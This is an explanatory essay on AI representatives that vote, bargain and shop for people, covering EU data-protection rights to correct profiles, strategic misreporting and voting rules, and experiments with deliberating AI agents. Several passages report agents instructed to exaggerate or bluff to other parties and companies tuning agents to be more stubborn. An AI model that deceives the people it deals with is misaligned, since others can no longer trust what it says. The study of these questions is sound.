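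This helps Ana if she types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering system. It fits badly when her own representative orders 11, because she didn't make the error. In the EU, a consumer who buys online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, so it wouldn't matter who made the mistake. Since June 2026, businesses that sell through a website or app have had to provide a way to cancel online. The right has exceptions, such as goods made to order. It also doesn't cover purchases from private individuals, so the buyer of the duplicate snowboard in Anthropic's experiment would have had to rely on the seller's goodwill.

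Courts may also set aside a contract when one side knew that the other was making a serious mistake, but the law doesn't treat a program as knowing anything. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a currency exchange, trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the seller sued. The court considered what the seller's programmer had known and intended when writing the software, found no attempt to exploit such a mistake, and ruled for the seller. That approach will be harder to apply to a language model, because its developer didn't program the decision that led to the price.

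The United Nations' trade law commission proposed a test better suited to such systems in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The other party can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The test would probably cover an offer of €22,000 for a €220 sofa. But most errors in this field are smaller, and a seller wouldn't recognise a slight overpayment, like those made by the weaker agents in Project Deal, as a mistake. A model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

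### Seeing and correcting the profile

None of this lets Ana change the system's model of her, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does, at least in part. Under Article 15, she can get a copy of her personal data from the company that holds it. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of her own. Under Article 19, the company must also pass the correction on to those who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty could deal with a gap on Habermolt, where a correction doesn't reach the agent's older opinions in other deliberations.

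It is less clear whether a guess about what someone wants can be "inaccurate". In the leading case, Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, asked to see his script after failing an open-book exam four times. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, and that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of that, and the candidate can't use data protection law to correct it later. The script would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed it up with someone else's, or if the comments didn't record the examiner's real assessment.

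Whether the entry "opposes any rise in the monthly charge" is wrong depends on how one describes its purpose. If it exists to record what Ana wants, so that a system can speak for her, it is wrong. A company might reply that the entry records what its model inferred from the April interview, and does so accurately. The first description seems much stronger for an AI representative, since the company offers the profile to Ana as an account of her wishes. It is weaker for an advertiser that never claimed to speak for her.

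The right to rectification is harder to apply to probabilities. European data protection authorities, in profiling guidelines revised in 2018, state that the right covers profiles and scores as well as the facts behind them. But they give the example of a patient profiled as belonging to the group most likely to get heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never falls ill, because the statistics may be right. The patient can still add a statement with further details. Similarly, Ana might not be able to get an entry such as "73% likely to oppose a rise" corrected. She would do better to add "I would accept €5 a month for the lift", since it would be hard to defend a representative that kept using the old probability after that.

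The Court returned to the question of proof in March 2025, in *Deldits*. A refugee in Hungary had asked the asylum authority to correct the gender in its register, and the authority wanted evidence of surgery. The Court held that a person may have to provide reasonable evidence that data are wrong, but that the authority couldn't demand proof of surgery. When the data are about Ana's preferences, her own statement will often be the best evidence.

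The company's answer may come too late for her anyway. A company normally has a month to answer, and can take up to two more for complex requests, while the cooperative's whole procedure lasts two weeks. Article 18 partly addresses this by letting people who dispute the accuracy of data require the company to stop using it, with a few exceptions, while it checks. An AI representative should automatically set aside a disputed entry until somebody has dealt with the dispute.

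### Objecting to the processing and contesting a decision

Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data when a company relies on its "legitimate interests", and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The right is absolute for direct marketing. If the company relies on its contract with Ana or on her consent, the general right to object doesn't apply. She can end the contract or withdraw consent, but withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use of her data unlawful.

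Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is necessary for a contract or based on explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The supplier of Ana's profile could therefore be making such a decision if a bank used the profile to refuse her a loan.

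Article 22 may not apply to Ana's vote, however, because the representative makes that decision on her behalf and it mainly affects forty households. The article was designed to protect people from automated decisions about them, while Ana's complaint is that the system misrepresented her views.

The Court's most useful recent ruling for Ana is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to understand which of her data the system had used and how. A formula alone would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. Ana would need this kind of explanation to see whether one line in her profile was the reason her vote did not go to the lift. But this right applies only to decisions covered by Article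 22, so for the vote she may have to rely on the ordinary right to a copy of her data.

Recent laws and proposals narrow some of these rights. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes including more scope to refuse access requests it considers abusive and more room for automated decisions in contracts. The UK had already replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules permit more automated decisions but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

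### Feeds with and without a profile

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people choose between recommender systems but doesn't give them control over their profiles. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from the smallest, to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed without profiling.

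In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep that choice, after Bits of Freedom complained that the apps returned people to the profiled feed. But turning off profiling is closer to revocation than to correction. Someone whose profile wrongly includes westerns can get recommendations that ignore all their tastes, but the Act doesn't require the platform to let them delete only the westerns. A private assistant that speaks for Ana in her cooperative is probably not an online platform, since the Act reserves that term for services that store information and spread it to the public.

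### Before the vote, after it and after the builders arrive

Ana has the most power before voting closes. In August, she could request a copy of her profile and correct it before the vote. In September, with the representative about to vote for the roof, she should cast her own vote first and deal with the profile later. This works only if the cooperative's rules count the principal's own vote over the representative's, whichever arrives first. If the rules counted the last vote instead, a representative that Ana hadn't notified could overwrite hers.

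Suppose she finds out the day after the roof has won by 21 votes to 19. Data protection law won't help her much with the count. Under the reasoning in *Nowak*, the minutes accurately record that the cooperative received a vote for the roof in her name, although they don't record what she wanted. She can ask for a note saying so, and for her neighbours to receive a correction of the comment about the monthly charge.

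Changing the result is harder. In Germany, for instance, a member of a cooperative has one month to challenge a resolution in court, and must show that it broke the law or the cooperative's rules. The cooperative broke no rule by counting a vote that seemed properly authorised, and switching Ana's vote would only produce a 20–20 tie. She has a better chance of persuading the members to vote again, especially if other people's representatives made the same mistake. Habermolt can recalculate a winner after every edit because no one has yet spent money on the result.

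Once the cooperative has signed with a roofing firm, the firm can normally rely on the contract if the people who signed had authority to bind the cooperative, even if something went wrong in the vote. Cancelling would probably mean paying compensation, and the forty households would bear the cost. Ana might claim compensation from the supplier of her representative under the GDPR, but she would have to prove both a breach and the harm it caused. Because she had only one vote out of forty, she would find it difficult to show that she would otherwise have had a working lift. The cooperative could protect its members more cheaply by sending each one a record of the vote cast in their name and waiting a week before signing anything.

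## When does it pay to mislead one's own representative?

If the cooperative gives members a week to correct the votes cast in their names, some may misstate their preferences to get a better outcome. This is called strategic misreporting, and it is possible wherever corrections affect the result, because a false correction has the same effect as a true one. Whether it benefits a member depends largely on how the group combines people's preferences and what everyone else does.

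### Three members and a repair budget

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to decide what share of next year's €60,000 should go on repairs. Ben wants 20%, Ana wants 40% and Carla wants 90%. Their representatives report these figures, and the cooperative spends the average:

(20 + 40 + 90) / 3 = 50

Carla would like more, so she changes her profile to 100. The average rises to 53.3, which moves another €2,000 into repairs. Nobody looking at the edit could tell it from an honest one. If her representative had recorded 60 by mistake, correcting that to 90 would have raised the average by 10 points, three times as much as the lie did.

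Ben and Ana can edit their profiles too. Ben wants 20 and is facing 53.3, so he reports 0, which brings the average down to 46.7. Ana can now get exactly the 40 she wants by reporting 20:

(0 + 20 + 100) / 3 = 40

At this point nobody can gain by changing their report. Ben can't go any lower, Carla can't go any higher, and Ana has what she wants. Carla started the exaggeration and ends up 10 points worse off than if everyone had been honest. Ben had twice as much room on the scale to exaggerate as she did, and Ana moved the average the rest of the way.

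The outcome isn't clearly worse for the group, since Ben and Ana both end up closer to what they wanted. But all three profiles are now false, so the cooperative can't use them to learn what its members think. Members who report honestly are also now at a disadvantage. If Ana had kept reporting 40 while the others exaggerated, the budget would have stayed at 46.7.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't remove the problem

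Averages are unusually easy to exploit, but every voting rule has some weakness of this kind. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers any rule that takes people's rankings of the options and picks one winner without using chance. At least one of the following must be true of such a rule:

- One person always decides the winner.
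- Only two options can ever win.
- Somebody can sometimes get a better result by giving a false ranking.

The Borda count, which WeBuildAI used to combine rankings, shows how the last of these works. Suppose three members rank four projects, and each ranking gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Ben and Carla both rank the roof first, then the lift, the courtyard and the balconies. Ana prefers the lift to the roof but otherwise agrees with them. If everyone is honest, the roof wins with 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points against the lift's 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. But if Ana falsely ranks the roof last, it gets only 6 points and the lift wins with 7, even though two of the three members prefer the roof.

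In September's vote between the roof budget and the budget for the lift and courtyard, neither Ana nor any other member could gain by voting for the one they liked less, because there were only two options and the majority won. But the members' comments had already influenced which two budgets reached the vote, and a member could have gained by exaggerating at that stage.

The theorem doesn't establish how often a lie would help, or whether anyone would notice the opportunity. In the Borda example, Ana needs a good idea of how the others will vote. Most voters don't have this information, but an AI representative that has read everyone's comments might, and it could test thousands of false rankings in a moment. The theorem also assumes that people might rank the options in any order. When preferences follow a simpler pattern, as with the repair budget, there are rules under which no one can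 gain by lying, such as taking the middle report instead of the average.

### Hiring someone tougher than oneself

In a negotiation, people can have another reason to want an agent whose goals differ from theirs. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in a 1956 essay on bargaining, later part of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. People often give way because the other side knows they would rather accept a poor deal than get none. An agent with instructions it can't change, or with its own reasons to stand firm, is harder to push. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver, because the company has a reputation to protect in later cases.

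Economists call this strategic delegation. In the 1980s, John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, applied it to companies. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by paying a manager partly for sales, because a rival that expects the manager to produce a lot will produce less. But if both owners do this, both companies produce more, the price falls, and both earn less than if their managers had pursued profit alone. When companies compete by setting prices instead, an owner can gain from a manager who is less aggressive.

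A similar trade-off applies when one person sells a desk. Suppose Carla would accept as little as €200, and the most a buyer would pay is equally likely to be anything from €200 to €400. The buyer's agent knows the buyer's true limit. If that limit is at least as high as the minimum Carla gave her own agent, the two agents set the price halfway between them. Otherwise there is no sale.

| Minimum Carla gives her agent | Chance of a sale | Average gain, counting no sale as zero |
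|---|---|---|
| €200 (the truth) | 100% | €50 |
| €267 | 67% | €67 |
| €350 | 25% | €41 |

Carla does best by overstating her minimum by about €67, although this loses her a third of the sales. If she overstates it by €150, she does worse than if she had been honest. The buyer can also mislead their own agent. If the buyer would pay up to €300 but tells the agent €240, and Carla tells hers €267 when her true minimum is €200, there is no sale, though any price between €200 and €300 would have suited both.

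Carla's false minimum works here because the agents follow a formula. Schelling's kind of toughness also requires the other side to know about the agent's instructions and believe that they won't change. This conflicts with the controls that make a representative safe to use. If the buyer's agent knows that Carla will get a message before the talks fail and can override her agent, it has good reason to hold out until she does. A representative that is easy to correct therefore can't commit her to much. The results of Project Deal suggest that telling it to bargain hard may not help either.

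### Leaving the representative to guess

People can also mislead a representative by leaving things out. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people, Alice and Bob, who each decide how much to tell an AI that will speak for them. The AI starts with a default assumption μ about what people in general want. If a person with preference θ reveals a share α of their information, the preference that the AI learns, θ′, has the expected value

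E(θ′) = λ(α) × θ + [1 − λ(α)] × μ

The weight λ(α) rises from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. The AI therefore expresses a mixture of the person's real preference and its own default. The group's decision is the average of what the two representatives express, and each person wants to minimise

(own preference − group decision)² + cost of revealing

The cost includes the time and effort of explaining oneself, and privacy concerns can add to it. It rises ever more steeply as a person reveals more. Chen and colleagues assume that revealing everything would be infinitely costly, so nobody in the model does.

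For their simulations they use a weight equal to α and a cost of −ln(1 − α). If the AI's default is 0, a person who reveals anything stops at the point where

own preference × (own preference − group decision) = 1 / (1 − α)

Suppose Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3. By symmetry, the decision is 0, so 9 = 1 / (1 − α) and each reveals 89% of their information. They would have got the same result by taking part in person. Now suppose they both want 3. Each can rely on the other to move the decision toward 3, so each reveals only 67%, and the group settles on 2 even though both wanted 3.

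When people disagree, each has to reveal more to stop the other from pulling the decision away, but when they agree, each is tempted to free-ride. The temptation is greatest for someone whose views are close to the AI's default. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 1, Bob reveals nothing and Alice reveals 81%. The decision is then about 1.2, much closer to what Bob wants than the 2 they would have reached if both had spoken for themselves.

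The person whose views are further from the default always reveals at least as much as the other. This is worrying for members with unusual views, who already have the most to correct. Using representatives never brings the decision closer to the two people's wishes overall than taking part directly, but it can be worthwhile when taking part directly requires a lot of effort.

The model lets people withhold information but not lie. On average, what the AI expresses has to fall between the default and the truth, so Alice can leave it uncertain about what she wants but can't tell it she wants 9. She would if she could, because against Bob's honest −3, a report of 9 brings the average to the 3 she wants. Bob would answer with −15, Alice with 21, and they would keep exaggerating until they reached the ends of the scale. The same conflict that makes people more informative in this model would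 make them less truthful if it allowed false statements.

### Instructing the agent to push

Experiments have begun to test what people achieve by telling their AI representatives to push. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that interview people and then argue for them in a group that writes AI policy. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, began with simulated people, or personas, each based on a life story written by a language model.

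The first task was too easy to give anyone much reason to exaggerate, because written principles can accommodate almost everybody. In 1,000 deliberations, agents drafted rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and every discussion ended as early as it could because everyone already agreed. In 90% of cases, the rule a persona most wanted was in its own group's policy.

The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Five agents divided a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. Each agent sent one message per round, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent revised the budget after each round.

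Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the persona had wanted before the discussion:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences on the four priorities)

If a persona wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group divides it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Each agent received random instructions from its persona on message length (5 to 100 words), how cooperative to be, and whether to argue from logic or from emotion and identity. Some agents were also told to argue for the persona's exact percentages, and others to exaggerate them. The researchers also randomised the speaking order and the underlying model. Of 6,000 deliberations, 53 dropped out because a model refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

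Personas had more influence when their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later in the round or gave numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on each of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. The balance between logic and emotion made no detectable difference. Exaggerating worked better than giving no numbers, but not as well as stating the persona's real percentages.

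A second experiment of 6,000 deliberations, with every representative running on a Gemini model, gives an idea of the size of these effects.

| Change | Effect on similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
| One point less cooperative on a 10-point scale | +0.34 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | +0.44 |
| Stating the persona's percentages, compared with no numbers | +2.45 |
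| Exaggerating the percentages, compared with no numbers | +2.12 |

These shifts are small on a 100-point scale, but having a representative in the group at all brought the group only 6.2 points closer to the persona's wishes than other groups discussing the same topic. Stating exact numbers had about 40% as large an effect. If the effect of length is steady across the range, writing 100 words instead of 5 moved the result by about 3.4 points, more than half as much as having a representative.

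The result on exaggeration favors honesty, but only tentatively. In the Gemini experiment, the gap between exaggerated and accurate numbers could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The agents instructed to exaggerate were also told to wait until the group had its first draft. If the draft had a priority at 40% and the persona wanted 60%, the agent was to say it needed 100%. These agents may have done worse because they didn't give numbers earlier, when doing so could have shaped the draft. An agent that exaggerated from the start might have done better.

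The study shows that the mediator matters. Under averaging, an extreme number always moves the result by a fixed amount. A language model that reads the arguments and writes a compromise can give an extreme number less weight, although the study doesn't show that this is why exaggeration added so little. The same model wrote every budget in both experiments, and exaggeration might have more effect on another.

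These personas also gave their own agents their real views, then told some of them to bluff. That keeps the profile accurate, but it makes the representative say false things to everyone else. If developers build representatives that refuse to bluff, people who want to exaggerate will have to lie to their representatives instead, which will make their profiles less accurate.

### How 746 people judged their agents

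Anthis and colleagues then tested a simpler version with American adults, 746 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person went through three processes in random order, on different topics. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in a similar group. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

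Participants rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale, averaging 7.6 for speaking for themselves, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They rated having an agent as fairer than the single AI, and about as fair as speaking for themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The 68% figure matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire. Agents closed a little under 60% of the satisfaction gap when participants compared the three processes directly, and 40% in ratings given during the discussions.

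People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion directly, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but it fits the worry that people who send a representative miss arguments that might have changed their minds. Participants mostly agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though Fell's energy study is a reason not to rely too much on their assessment.

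The researchers told the agents not to deceive anyone and gave participants no way to order a bluff, so this experiment doesn't show how many people would exaggerate if they could. But there were signs that people want a forceful representative. Participants whose agents happened to be less cooperative liked having an agent more, compared with speaking for themselves. One participant whose agent gave in too easily wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." A company that adjusted its agents to please their users might therefore make the agents steadily more stubborn, without anyone asking for that.

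Pushing works for an individual partly because others push less. If all five agents write 100 words and refuse to compromise, they can't all gain influence over a fixed budget, and the discussion gets longer and less friendly. Anthis and colleagues raise the same concern about instructions that anyone could use, and 80% of their participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

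### People who train their recommendations

Recommender systems offer better evidence of what people do when nobody has asked them to be strategic. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's tastes. After a practice session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The player actually picked songs at random for everyone.

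People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. People who expected recommendations skipped through songs faster and gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But the people who heard about listening time gave fewer likes than a group who heard nothing about the algorithm, although nobody had mentioned likes to either group.

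The experiment mostly shows participants giving more feedback, which isn't the same as giving false feedback. The evidence of false feedback comes from what they wrote afterwards about the experiment and their use of other platforms. One had liked a song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, so that similar ones wouldn't fill their feeds. About 47% described changing their behaviour to influence an algorithm, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its totals varied a lot between them.

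Other surveys also find that this behaviour is common. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports that about 60 of 100 American TikTok users took steps to shape their feeds. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 people had interacted with a post, or avoided doing so, to shape other people's feeds. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) nevertheless predicts that most users will simply choose what they like. The survey findings and this prediction could both be right if people try to shape feeds only occasionally. The surveys were also small and recruited people through online work platforms, whose users may think about algorithms more than most people do.

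Most of these people give false signals because the recommender misinterprets honest ones, not because they want to cheat anyone. It is meant to show them things they like, which is also what they want. But someone who likes one song by a band has no way to say "just this one". Ana might give false signals for the same reason. If her representative keeps dropping "if we can manage that" from what she says, she may start claiming to want a higher charge just to stop it from opposing one. Some misreporting would therefore disappear if the system interpreted people more accurately, but Carla's would not, because her representative's model of her is already perfect.

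False signals can do harm even when the platform and its users want the same thing. Haupt and colleagues model a platform with a majority and a minority group. Both like mainstream videos, and each also likes a type of its own. Minority users worry that the platform will mistake them for majority users, so they watch every video of their own type, including ones they don't enjoy, and skip mainstream videos they would have liked. The platform then infers that the minority's tastes are narrower than they are. This makes it harder for any minority user to get the right recommendations without choosing videos strategically too. In the model, each of them would do at least as well if the rest of their group behaved naturally.

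### One lie, many decisions

A false signal can also mislead the system when the system makes a different decision. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a film service that sorts viewers into those who like horror, comedy, or everything. One viewer likes horror and a few unusual comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the service puts her in the last group and half of what it shows her is comedy. If she ignores the comedies, it shows her almost only horror. She is happier, and the company is better off because she clicks more often.

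Her history can mislead the company when it is used for another purpose, such as predicting how she would respond if the company showed fewer toxic films. The predictions may be wrong because she chose her past clicks to suit the old system and would choose differently under the new one. Cen and colleagues show that giving the service a richer set of viewer types, which would normally help, can make its results worse.

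A preference profile is more exposed to this problem than a viewing history, since people want one representative to handle many kinds of decision. Carla told hers that she wants the whole budget spent on repairs, when she wants 90%. In November, a local gardener offers to replant the courtyard for €3,000, half the usual price. Carla would gladly accept, since that is well within the 10% she wants to spend on other things. Her representative votes against the offer without asking her, because the entry she wrote leaves no doubt about what she wants.

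The lie therefore pays only if

gain from the first decision > number of later decisions × chance that the lie affects each one × average loss when it does

Suppose Carla values the extra repairs at 10, the false entry affects one later decision in ten, and she loses 5 each time it does. She comes out ahead only if her representative makes fewer than 20 further decisions using that entry. A representative that only votes twice a year would take a decade to make that many, but one that also shops, makes bookings and answers surveys for her could do so in a week.

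Carla could reduce this harm by leaving her profile alone and giving a separate instruction for the budget, as the personas did in the study by Anthis and colleagues. She could also plan to change the entry back after the vote, but she would have to remember, and anything the system had inferred from the entry in the meantime might remain. If the false entry leads to a vote she dislikes, she will have trouble contesting it, because the representative followed her profile, and to prove that the profile was wrong she would have to tell her neighbours why.

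## Can a system resist gaming and still accept honest corrections?

Carla's lie about the repair budget worked because the cooperative averaged everyone's reports. It could use the median, or middle report, instead. Ben, Ana and Carla want to spend 20%, 40% and 90% on repairs, so the median is 40%. If Carla raises her report to 100%, the median is still 40%. She can only move it by reporting less than 40%, which takes it further from the 90% she wants. Similarly, Ben can only raise the median, and he wants it lower. Ana already has the result she wants.

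Many honest corrections also don't change the median. If Carla's representative had recorded 60 instead of 90, correcting the mistake would leave the median at 40. A correction affects the result only if it changes the middle report or changes which report is in the middle. If the representative had recorded 30, the median would have been 30, and correcting the report to 90 would have raised the median to 40.

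In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules resist lying in this way. His result applies to single-peaked preferences, where each person has a favourite point on a scale and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a budget with two items. If a rule treats voters alike, never jumps when a report changes slightly and gives nobody a reason to lie, it must take the median of the voters' reports and a set of fixed extra reports, called phantoms, with one more phantom than there are voters.

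Phantoms can make the result fairer. Suppose 21 of the forty members want to spend everything on repairs and 19 want to spend nothing. The plain median is 100 percent. With 41 phantoms spaced evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the median is 52.5 percent, which is also the members' average in this case. Members still can't gain by lying, because the phantoms are fixed.

### Budgets with several items

Taking a separate median for each item doesn't work when there are three or more, because the medians may not add up to the budget. In this example, adapted from Freeman and colleagues, they add up to 110%:

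| Share of the budget (%) | Roof | Lift | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana wants | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Ben wants | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Carla wants | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Separate medians | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Moving phantoms | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The last row shows the solution Freeman and colleagues propose. The phantoms start at zero for every item and rise until the medians add up to 100%. Here they stop at 0, 20, 40 and 60.

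Lying can't bring the budget closer to what the liar wants, even though a false report can change where the phantoms stop. In the proof, the phantoms first stay still, so a lie can only leave each item where it was or push it away from what the liar wants. The phantoms then move to restore the total, which can at most undo the harm the lie did. If Ana claims to want everything spent on the courtyard, the budget becomes 50, 25 and 25, and its distance from what she really wants, added up over the three items, rises from 80 points to 100.

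But the courtyard's share has risen from 20% to 25%. The proof assumes that people mind every misplaced euro equally. If Ana cares much more about the courtyard than about the other two items, her lie has left her better off.

The rule can also leave honest members worse off than necessary. Moving 10 points from the courtyard to the lift would bring the budget closer to what Ben wants and leave it just as far from what Ana and Carla want, but the rule doesn't do this. Freeman and colleagues prove that no moving-phantom rule can both avoid such waste and divide money in proportion to support when each voter wants it all spent on one item. The only moving-phantom rule that avoids the waste strongly favours majorities. If 100 people want everything spent on one item and 99 want everything spent on another, the first item gets the whole budget. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful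 Budget Aggregation*, later found truthful rules outside this family, but proved that the same limits on fairness apply to them.

The format of the reports also affects whether people can gain by lying. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies budgets that a group can only divide into whole units, such as blocks of €10,000. If voters can ask for fractions of a block, a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies and they can again gain by lying. If they must report in whole blocks, some rules still give them no reason to lie. Letting Ana correct her profile more precisely could therefore make it easier for her neighbours to cheat.

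### Learning from feedback that may be false

A cooperative's mediating program could learn what to write from members' choices between pairs of drafts, without an explicit voting rule. Developers train chatbots in much the same way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when people give false feedback to such a system. In the paper's model, each person gives a weight to every feature of an output, and the system estimates those weights and looks for the output with the highest average score.

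One of their examples has two people and two features. Suppose Ben cares only about low cost and Ana only about easy access. Draft A scores 0.5 on both, while draft B scores 0.75 on cost and 0 on access. If both people are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75. If Ben instead chooses as if he disliked easy access as much as he likes low cost, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Ben's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ana gets nothing.

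In the worst case, a single dishonest person can make the output of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. A strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by lying, can also perform badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any such method can fall to 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 2.5% for forty members. The proof treats learning from feedback as a form of voting, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one person decides the outcome or only two options can win. That person might want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options might be worthless to almost everybody. The 1/k figure is a worst case, and members who mostly agreed would lose much less.

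The paper proposes a compromise in which the system estimates each person's weights and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the output that would do best under the least favourable plausible medians. People can still gain a little by lying, but the upper bound on that gain halves when each person makes four times as many comparisons. Stronger protection therefore requires honest members to answer more questions too. The guarantee also requires that the system can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which isn't possible under a fixed budget because money spent on the roof isn't available for the lift.

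### Charging people for changing the result

Median rules largely ignore how strongly people feel. Payments can take this into account without rewarding exaggeration. In the best-known method, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, members say how much their favourite option is worth to them in euros. The option with the highest total wins, and anyone who changed the result pays what the change cost everyone else.

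Suppose the roof is worth €200 to Ben, while the lift is worth €150 to Carla and €100 to Ana. The lift wins by €250 to €200. Without Ana, the roof would have won by €200 to €150, so her vote cost the others €50 overall and she pays that amount. By the same reasoning, Carla pays €100 and Ben pays nothing.

If Ana says €40 to avoid the €50 charge, the roof wins and she gives up something worth €100 to her. If Ben says €300, he gets the roof but has to pay €250, which is more than it is worth to him. An honest correction can still decide the outcome. If Ana's representative had recorded €30, the roof would have won until Ana corrected the figure to €100.

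This protection works only against people acting alone. If Ana and Carla agree to report €1,000 each, neither changes the result by herself, so neither pays. The cooperative also can't simply share the €150 among the members, because they would then have a reason to influence one another's charges. Wealthier members can more easily afford a high figure, which many people would find unacceptable in a vote about access to their own homes.

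People also find it hard to put a price on every option. In a combinatorial auction, people bid for bundles of items, and six items make 63 possible bundles. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could work out the prices from a few questions. The model bid for simulated people in auctions of electronics, jams, and scooters and bikes. An older kind of proxy needed ten interactions with each bidder before the auction achieved 75% of the maximum possible total value. A proxy that used a language model to estimate the value of bundles it hadn't asked about needed four, and one that also began with an open-ended question needed two.

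The language-model proxies multiplied their own estimates by 0.75 to avoid overpaying. If Ana's proxy estimated that a bundle was worth €80 to her, it would bid €60, and she might lose the bundle to someone who valued it at €70. She could correct this by stating the bundle's value herself, because the proxy would then use her figure in full.

The experiment provides little evidence about gaming, because GPT-4o mini played both the proxies and the bidders, and Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders told their proxies the truth. They also used a different type of auction from the one described above. It set prices as high as the reported values allowed, so a bidder who understated a value and still won could pay less. Huang and colleagues suggest that people speaking in ordinary language may find it hard to work out which lies would benefit them, but this remains untested.

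### Letting the representative do the strategising

Another approach is to leave the rule unchanged and let representatives exploit it for people who tell them the truth. Economists call the reasoning behind this the revelation principle. Suppose each person has a best way to exaggerate, given what everyone else is doing. A machine could ask people what they really want and then exaggerate for them. They would have no reason to lie to it, because it would already achieve whatever their best lie could, and a false profile would make it pursue the wrong goal.

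Freeman and colleagues give an example in which strategic spending leads to the same budget as honest reports. Each member gets one credit per item and can spend any part of it, and the budget is divided in proportion to the total credits spent on each item. With the wishes in the earlier table, Ana's best move is to spend full credits on the lift and courtyard and nothing on the roof. Ben spends his on the roof and lift, and Carla spends hers only on the roof. The lift and roof get 2 credits each and the courtyard gets 1, so their shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. The moving phantoms produced the same shares from honest reports, and Freeman and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree once nobody can gain by changing their spending. The cooperative could therefore ask for honest reports instead of using the credit system.

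If the system still rewards strategic behavior, the representatives have to be good at it. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this for voting in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* It uses 600 small elections, and in half of them the model can get a better result by lying. They check every possible ballot, so they know whether a lie would work. Their paper gives only baselines, with no results for language models. A random ballot succeeds in 22% of the elections where lying can help, and a model would have to beat that to show any skill.

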